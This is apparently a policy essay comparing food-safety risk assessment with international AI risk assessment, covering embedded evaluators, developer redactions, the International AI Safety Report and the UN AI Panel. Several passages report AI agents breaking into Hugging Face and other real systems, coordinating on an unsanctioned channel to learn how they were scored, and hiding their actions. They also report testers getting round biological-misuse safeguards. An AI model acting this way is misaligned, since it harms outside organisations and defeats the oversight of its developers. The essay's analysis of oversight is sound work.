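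JECFA does most of the risk assessment for food, because it estimates people's intake as well as a safe dose. So far, the Network's guidance covers roughly the first step, hazard identification, and only one way of doing it. Each government must then do the rest of the science and work out the risk for itself before it decides how much risk to accept.

A government with a large institute can work out what a test score means for its own country. Kenya and other countries with fewer evaluators may get a reliable score but have little idea what it means for them. A joint risk model would be more useful to them than another agreed test, even if it gave a wide range of estimates and showed where the experts disagreed.

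### Who sets the limit

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work in other industries. An organisation first sets criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable, then estimates the risk, then compares the estimate with the criteria. This is close to the Codex rule that risk managers should set the policy before the scientists begin. Setting the criteria first also makes them harder to change once the results are known.

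The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, follows a similar order but lets companies set the criteria. The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they are complying with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter writes down and justifies how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It normally defines measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. It must also allow a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

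The company therefore sets both the threshold and the margin that mattered so much in the invented example, whereas a sweetener manufacturer can't set the acceptable daily intake for its own product. The AI Office can examine the company's reasons and challenge them, but the Code has no common figure.

The reasons to start with the companies are that they know their models best and that an official limit might soon be out of date. But a company loses money if it decides its model is too dangerous to sell, and two companies may accept different levels of the same risk. The AI Office will find it hard to say which is wrong. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code tells companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and experts don't agree on what it is.

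California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, instead sets its threshold by the amount of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single event. Voters can understand and debate those figures more easily than a score on hacking puzzles. But a developer still has to judge whether a model that solves 31 of 50 puzzles could contribute to $1 billion in damage, and the Network's guidance doesn't explain how.

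## Who supplies the evidence and chooses the experts

Even if ten governments agree on how to test an AI model, they can't test it unless its developer lets them. Assessors also depend on companies in food safety, where EFSA's experts don't answer to the politicians who make the rules, but most of the safety studies they read come from companies that want to sell the product. After BSE, European governments learned to keep assessors apart from ministries. It is harder to keep them apart from companies, because assessors need to understand the product and the company usually knows more about it than anyone else.

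### Studies the applicant pays for

A company that wants approval for a new pesticide, sweetener or GM crop in the EU hires a laboratory and pays for the safety studies. Otherwise taxpayers would pay to test products that only the company profits from. Jackson and Jansen (2009), two economists at the World Trade Organization, add in *Risk assessment in the international food safety policy arena* that companies study their products anyway, to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations, so ignoring their findings would be wasteful.

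But whoever pays for research may influence it. Jackson and Jansen point to reviews of medical research in which company-sponsored studies tended to favour the sponsor. A 2003 review by Justin Bekelman and colleagues, one of those they cite, pooled results on 1,140 studies and found that the odds of a pro-industry conclusion were 3.6 times as high when industry funded the study. If independent studies favoured a product half the time, industry-funded ones would favour it 78% of the time. Some of this difference may not be due to bias, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work.

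A company can also choose which studies to send. Suppose a substance is harmful and one animal study has an 80% chance of detecting the harm. A single study then misses it 20% of the time. If the company runs three studies and submits only one that found nothing, it will have such a study almost half the time:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

Even if every laboratory works honestly, assessors can get the wrong impression when companies don't give them all the studies. In 2023, Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, two researchers in Stockholm, looked at 35 studies of whether pesticides harm the developing brain, all of which companies had given to the American EPA. They found that the companies had not given nine of these studies to the European authorities.

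### What the EU changed in 2019

In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate. It also asked for public authorities, not companies, to commission the studies behind pesticide approvals. The European Commission refused, because it thought companies should bear the cost of proving their products safe, but it proposed a law to make the studies more open. The EU passed the law in 2019, and it took effect in March 2021:

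- A company and its laboratory must register a study with EFSA before starting it.
- If the company leaves out a registered study or submits an unregistered one without a good reason, it has to apply again and wait an extra six months.
- EFSA publishes the studies early in its assessment, except for details that the company can show should stay confidential, and asks the public for other evidence.
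- In a serious controversy, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study of its own.

Registration deals with the problem of the three studies, because EFSA would know that the other two existed. Its effect on EFSA's conclusions is difficult to measure, because there is no register of earlier studies to compare with and companies can still submit studies they began before March 2021. Repeating Mie and Rudén's comparison using newer studies would be a good test of that effect.

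The company still chooses the laboratory and much of the study design. Publishing the studies also does not show how a panel weighed them, and outsiders needed to know that to settle the argument over the aspartame count.

### JECFA's evidence

JECFA doesn't run a laboratory or commission studies. Before each meeting it calls for data, and it expects manufacturers to send everything relevant, published or not. It wants full results because a summary could contain the sponsor's interpretation. Jackson and Jansen conclude that JECFA's evidence is "only as neutral as" the research that companies and governments fund.

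A company that competes with imports may want a standard stricter than necessary, and an exporter may want a looser one. Both can lobby their governments, and the larger national delegations to Codex often include people from the industries affected. Poor countries often lack data on what their people eat, so JECFA may judge their exposure badly even if nobody tries to influence it.

The UN agencies choose JECFA's experts from rosters and try to include different regions and schools of thought. The experts declare their own and their spouses' interests. These declarations can reveal an expert's connection to a company, but not who paid for the studies the expert reads. Jackson and Jansen therefore wanted JECFA's reports to name each study's funder, and suggested that Codex's scientific committees could commission research themselves.

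Jackson and Jansen also wanted JECFA to assess a range of policies. Codex had typically asked it to compare only two, although the rules allowed for more. A country that rejected the common standard could then choose another option that JECFA had already assessed. Jackson and Jansen admitted that this might make governments less likely to agree on one standard, but that is no drawback if the aim is to share the science and decide separately.

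### Developers hold the models and the logs

Independent scientists can buy a sweetener and feed it to rats, as the Ramazzini Institute did with aspartame, but they can't test an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. Testing released models may not be enough either. Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Testing a finished model shortly before its release couldn't have caught the paper's example, a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

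Developers also hold the records of what their models have done, and even they can miss things in them. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced after searching about 141,000 transcripts that Claude had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed the omission in August while gathering files requested by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, before METR had read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

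The UK AI Security Institute depended less on Anthropic when it ran its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model did things outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had observed this directly and published a report in August.

### Who may redact, delay or veto

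In the autumn of 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can read that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR staff members laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. It compared them to the inspectors regulators station in large banks.

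*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's terms for publication. OpenAI's terms are stricter, as the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
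|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's | A handful of models and selected records, for six weeks | An agreed scope, for four months |
| What can the company keep out of the report? | Only material in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model designs | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
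| What can the evaluators say about the limits? | Whether they think a cut was justified | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether cuts affected the conclusions | How cuts affected the conclusions |

Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the company's four assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can ask them to delay. The four include METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

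OpenAI also has some control over who the experts are and what they can publish. It must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumors, but it also gives OpenAI a say over what its employees can reveal. If the company refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

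In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. One useful protection is that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings.

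Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, so it avoids one problem of the food system. But OpenAI still decides who gets access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR is small, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can end its access. The last objection is the most serious, and it doesn't apply to bank inspectors, because the law gives them access.

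### What the public version left out

METR's reviews show what an outsider can learn from private material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers worked before the new arrangement began and had access only to the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

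Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A government that read only the public report could have reached the same verdict of low risk and still made a bad decision. If the risk is low because monitoring works, a more capable model may be safe too, but if it is low because the models can't do much, the verdict no longer holds once they improve. An international body that reads only published material, as the UN Panel does, would have missed this difference.

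METR learned more from its next project, but the public could check less of it. Between August and October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

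Anthropic could cut any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader right than the one it announced in October. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed the kinds of evidence that were missing. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the cuts.

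The private material again mattered because an estimate was close to a threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

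### What governments keep from each other

Government institutes may also withhold what they learn. The British and American institutes have the best access to the leading developers, and Thurnherr (2025) considered what those two institutes should share with the rest of the Network.

| Proposal | Information | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards and software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute | Useful to everyone, with little risk |
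| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts, test results after a model's release | Some methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could help criminals |
| Hold back, or share only with close allies | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Leaks could help rivals, and developers might stop cooperating |

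The Network's joint work has mostly been limited to information that is safest to share, such as agreed methods and tests of open models, which don't need a developer's permission. The American government was less forthcoming with its results on DeepSeek's R1, which it delayed.

Thurnherr's plan is sensible for two institutes that rely on developers' goodwill. But it would leave Kenya with good instructions for testing but no results for an important new model until after its release. Thurnherr also warns that sharing can go too far. If every institute adopts the same methods, they may all make the same mistake, so some duplication is worthwhile.

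### What better access would cost

A law could give assessors access that a company can't withdraw, as the EU AI Act does for the Commission. But a company under legal orders may hand over only what officials ask for, and officials may not know what to ask for. An international body would also have no market from which it could ban a company that refused. To compel access, it would need a treaty, or national governments willing to use their powers on its behalf and share what they obtained.

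Resident evaluators can discover questions that outsiders would not have thought to ask, but they are expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses use AI, so it has an interest in their trusting it. There is no settled way to fund independent evaluation yet, and companies could ignore what residents find. Residents may also become too friendly with the people they assess, and courts may run short of independent advisers, a problem Canada warned about in the hormones case.

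Tiered disclosure would be less demanding. A small international team could read everything, governments could receive a confidential summary, and the public could see the conclusions and as much of the evidence as possible. But most countries would have to trust a few readers whose work they couldn't repeat. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says repeatable tests matter as well as access.

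Two rules would make that trust easier to give. The first would require the team to state beside each conclusion whether secret evidence had changed it, and in which direction, as METR did for Anthropic's monitoring. The second would require developers to justify each redaction, as companies must under EU food law when they want part of a study kept confidential.

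## The record of the shared AI assessments

Two groups of scientists already try to give every government the same account of AI's risks. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the UN Panel. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second. Neither group can make a company open its records, so both work mainly from published research. Governments have now received two editions of the report and the Panel's first two publications, which is enough to check how well the scientists kept policy out of their findings and what governments have objected to so far.

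### A report that governments don't approve

Governments asked for the report at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and Britain chose Bengio to lead it. The first full edition came out in January 2025.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote the drafts. Three groups then commented on the whole text: advisers nominated by governments and international organisations, senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The governments' nominees gave "technical feedback only", and the writers used it where they thought it appropriate. Governments could not hold up a sentence, though they can when the IPCC approves a summary.

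Governments have more influence over the report in other ways. The UK AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The British and Indian technology ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. India's minister called fair access to computing power and data essential. That is a policy position, but the minister signed the foreword, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a finding.

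The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Bengio said the change followed extensive consultation and would complement the UN Panel's broader work. The UK institute had dropped bias from its own work a year earlier, though there is no sign that it pressed the report's writers to do the same. A government worried about biased hiring software will find less to use in the newer edition.

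### Who backed the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The list includes China but not the United States, although an American official advised on the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed in February that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

Backing the report commits a government to very little. The government nominates an adviser, and the report carries a disclaimer that its text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported the work. The American decision not to back the report therefore couldn't block or change it. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT still helped to write it, and American companies reviewed it. But the decision did weaken the report's authority somewhat, because a minister elsewhere who dislikes a finding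 can now say that the country with the leading AI companies doesn't back the report.

Bengio and colleagues say they make no specific policy recommendations. The clearest example of this approach is their "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may be stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be seriously harmed in the meantime. This is the problem of inductive risk in everyday language, and Bengio and colleagues describe both mistakes without claiming that one is worse.

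### The terms of the UN Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel through a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). Under the resolution, the Panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs when it thinks them necessary. The Panel analyses existing research and does not cover military uses of AI.

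| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who writes it | More than 30 writers under Bengio | 40 members whom the Secretary-General proposed and the Assembly appointed |
| What governments can do to the text | Their nominees comment, and the writers decide | Nothing directly, but the Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year |
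| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | The UN's digital technology office, with staff from other UN agencies |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |

Governments tightened the Panel's terms over the summer of 2025. A June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The final resolution requires them to do so, allows no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same employer, and requires donations to the Panel to be public.

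The harder argument was about how closely to tie the Panel to governments. Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that developing countries wanted governments to guide the Panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel that governments might use to influence the Panel.

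The richer countries got most of what they wanted. The Oxford group had proposed a council of 40 states that could review the annual report and add footnotes to it, but the resolution includes nothing like that. The UN doesn't review or approve the findings either, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

Oweke thinks such a panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Readers doubt the science if governments are too involved, but governments may ignore it if they are shut out. The IPCC involves governments at nearly every stage and takes six or seven years over each assessment. The UN Panel is much faster, but governments have less reason to see its questions as their own. The meetings with the Assembly could help if governments used them to say what they need to know, as the National Academies advised American agencies to do in 1996,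 and left the answers to the scientists.

Oweke is also concerned that nobody gave the Panel any rules of procedure. In the IPCC, member governments decide how authors handle conflicts of interest, drafts and disagreements. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel, so they adopted a vague resolution. That leaves two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to work out the rules, and most of their colleagues are new to UN procedure. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed.

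### The forty members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The 40 chosen first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

Four members have their main jobs at American technology companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* gives their posts:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.
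- Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, and also a professor at Stanford.

The limit of two members per country doesn't account for this, because the four count as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian. The two American members are both university professors. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic, but other members have commercial ties too. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank, and Jian Wang founded the cloud computing business of the Chinese company Alibaba.

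Four members out of 40 can't outvote the rest, and they know things about large AI systems that academics may not. The Panel would have trouble finding 40 experts with no connection to the industry, so readers need to be able to see the connections its members have. Members have to disclose their interests, but the Panel hadn't published their declarations when it released its first report.

The Panel also overlaps with the International AI Safety Report. Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the Panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. If the two bodies agree, governments shouldn't treat that as confirmation by two independent groups.

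### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Its central warning, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The page also describes the same evidence dilemma as the International AI Safety Report.

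Some findings are much more specific. According to the law firm Marks & Clerk, the Panel reported that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. It also reported that extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that better prompts can add 27%. Those two figures match the results of experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran on British adults. The Panel warned that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places, so a government in Kenya or Indonesia can't be sure the same percentages apply there.

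Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the Panel's independence within a week. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, noted that the Panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. They said the omission was not evidence that anyone had captured the Panel, but they wanted it to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts.

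They also thought the Panel had played down its disagreements by saying only that "no member endorses every point". This is the more serious problem for a shared assessment. Under Codex's working principles, JECFA is supposed to record minority opinions, and in the hormones case the WTO's judges said a government may sometimes act on one, which it can't do without knowing what the minority thought. With 40 members from so many fields, there must have been some real disputes.

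Tucker and colleagues add that the Panel warned about developers testing their own models and then relied heavily on developers' evidence. The Panel had little choice, since developers hold so much of the evidence, but it could have marked which findings depended on them. Tucker and colleagues also criticize the Panel for dwelling on the weaknesses of existing rules when it could have built on working laws such as the EU AI Act. But that would have meant judging which countries' laws work well, which could easily have looked like a recommendation.

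### Does a neutral definition hide who is responsible?

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objects to how the UN Panel defines AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares official definitions since 2019. That year the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The Panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them.

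Salvaggio thinks the Panel tried to be neutral but ended up taking a side, because a definition that leaves people out will lead policymakers to ask what AI does and forget to ask what companies designed it to do. For example, the Panel wrote about models "lying and cheating", while Salvaggio would rather discuss the training data, what the company chose to reward, and the design of the product. Salvaggio thinks the IPCC shows that scientists can stay neutral and still name a human cause, because it says plainly that human activity is warming the planet.

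The definition probably matters less than Salvaggio fears. Courts can hold a carmaker responsible for faulty brakes even if the definition of a car doesn't mention the manufacturer. The EU AI Act also leaves "human-defined" out of its definition, yet it puts most of its duties on the companies that build and use AI. The Panel itself found that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", a finding Salvaggio quotes and wishes the rest of the report had followed from.

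But Salvaggio is right that wording can assign blame. "The model deceived its user" and "the company trained the model in a way that rewarded deception" may describe the same event. The first makes people think about controlling machines, and the second about regulating companies. Assessors can reduce the problem by describing both the behaviour and, where known, the decisions that led to it.

### The brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

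The Panel released its first brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That is very fast for an international scientific body. The brief was an advance unedited version, timed for the week world leaders gather at the UN. Oweke had pointed out in June that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said all three had come together in a real system. The Panel gave two explanations. The simpler one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one was that current training methods can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own",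 knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

The Panel doesn't seem to have gathered new evidence about the incident. The resolution gives the Panel no power to demand a company's records, and the Panel's announcement mentions only the incident and wider research on misaligned agents, not private logs or tests. The evaluator METR had published a more detailed investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

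That motive fits both of the Panel's worries only loosely. An agent that breaks into another company to find out how it will be marked has clearly gone beyond its instructions. But it may have done so because its training rewarded high scores, in which case its goal came from OpenAI, even if OpenAI didn't intend it. Salvaggio's objection is stronger here than it was for the definition. "Goals of their own" makes the agents sound at fault, while California, which sued OpenAI over the attack in November, blames the company's safeguards.

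The Panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it added that uncertainty about this was not evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. A government can accept both statements whether it favours strict rules or none.

### Findings and policies, sentence by sentence

A simple test can separate findings from policies. A sentence states a finding if evidence could show that it is wrong and governments with opposite policies could both accept it. It implies a policy if it depends on how much risk is too much, or on who ought to act.

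| Sentence | Where it comes from | Finding or policy? |
|---|---|---|
| "Most risk management initiatives remain voluntary" | Bengio and colleagues | Finding |
| AI agents "can now reliably complete" some half-hour programming tasks | Bengio and colleagues | Finding, once "reliably" has a number |
| "Risks must be effectively managed" | Bengio and colleagues | Policy, but too general to favour any law |
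| "The primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions" | The Panel's July report, quoted by Salvaggio | Finding about causes, which points towards regulating companies |
| "Current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities" | The Panel's page on its July report | Partly a forecast, partly a judgement of how much protection is enough |
| "Basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" | The Panel's September press release | Finding, if the brief says which practices |
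| "The traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" | The Panel's September press release | Verdict that implies governments need a new model |

The half-hour figure shows how a measurement can depend on a choice. It was for tasks that models completed about 80% of the time. For tasks completed half the time, METR's measurements of the best models at the time gave more than two hours. Later models have far exceeded both figures, but the choice of success rate still matters. A company using an agent may need 80%, while 50% may be enough for a criminal who can try again.

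The Panel's central warning, that safeguards "cannot" keep up with capabilities, is the hardest to classify. To show that safeguards are falling behind, assessors would have to measure both, and some safeguards have improved quickly. In late 2025 the UK institute reported that its testers had needed about ten minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The Panel may still be right overall, but "cannot" is a stronger claim than saying that safeguards have fallen behind so far, and a government could do more with the testers' times than with the warning.

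A true sentence can also favour a policy through the standard of proof it uses. Common Dreams reports that when the Panel launched its report, Bengio said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. It is equally true that nobody has proved it will. The first sentence suggests that developers should have to prove safety, and the second that critics should have to prove danger. France had a similar disagreement with the EU's scientists over British beef.

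On this evidence, the International AI Safety Report stays closer to findings than the Panel does. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because two of the Panel's sentences come from a press release and one from a web page, and publicity usually simplifies. UN coverage of the Panel's report simplifies further. UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026) covered the July launch, where Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait. UN India's *AI explained* summarised the same report under the subtitle "Why the world needs to act now". Guterres is a politician and may properly call for action, but many people will see only the headline and may think that 40 scientists wrote it.

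### What governments voted on

Governments have made three formal decisions that concern the Panel.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | To create the Panel | No vote | | |
| February 2026 | To appoint its 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | To approve a Russian draft on AI governance, in committee | 79 | 57 | 47 |

Nobody asked for a vote in August 2025, but the speeches already showed different priorities. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the developing countries' bloc asked for help building its own AI capabilities and for a full part in governing AI, while the EU stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

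The United States asked for a vote on the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to try to regulate or stifle AI. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Neznamov because of his links to Russian state institutions.

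The Panel can't regulate anything, but the American objection makes some sense for a government that doesn't want international rules, because a shared assessment could lead to them. The resolution that created the Panel also set up a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the Panel's report. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must consult governments to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI. JECFA's advice on hormones was also only advice until Codex adopted it and the WTO gave Codex standards legal weight. The Panel's reports are still a long way from leading to rules.

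The third vote was much closer. In late November, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft from Russia. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, describes the draft in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) as supporting the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. The draft would also affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. According to Aleshin's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), Russia presented it as a way to stop a few countries and companies from monopolising the technology.

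EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which follows the UN's press release, reports a vote of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions. Russian state media report 42 abstentions. On either count, fewer than half of the participating countries supported the draft.

Most of the objections were about procedure:

- The EU said the draft tried to influence a separate UN review of digital policy before the real discussions had begun.
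- Britain said the text lacked consensus.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue.

The EU had welcomed the Panel in February and opposed the Russian draft in November, so opposing the draft did not mean opposing the Panel. Mexico voted for the draft but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) said the full Assembly would consider the draft in December, and there was no report of a vote there by 5 December.

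In the UN's accounts of the first two decisions and the reports of the third, no government disputed a scientific finding. Governments argued about the UN's role, money, procedure and one expert's employer. At Codex, by contrast, the EU and China disputed JECFA's assessment of ractopamine. But none of the UN votes asked governments to accept a finding, and the first two took place before the Panel had published any. Nothing the Panel has published so far obliges a country to open its market or restrict its companies, whereas a Codex limit or an EU hazard classification can. The lack of dispute may mean that governments accept the science, or that they have not yet needed to challenge it.

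Governments will have an easier way to show displeasure in 2027. The Panel is due to present a full report in New York in May, and the resolution lets the Assembly decide at its next review of digital policy whether the Panel should continue. A government that dislikes the report could vote to close the Panel without saying which finding was wrong.
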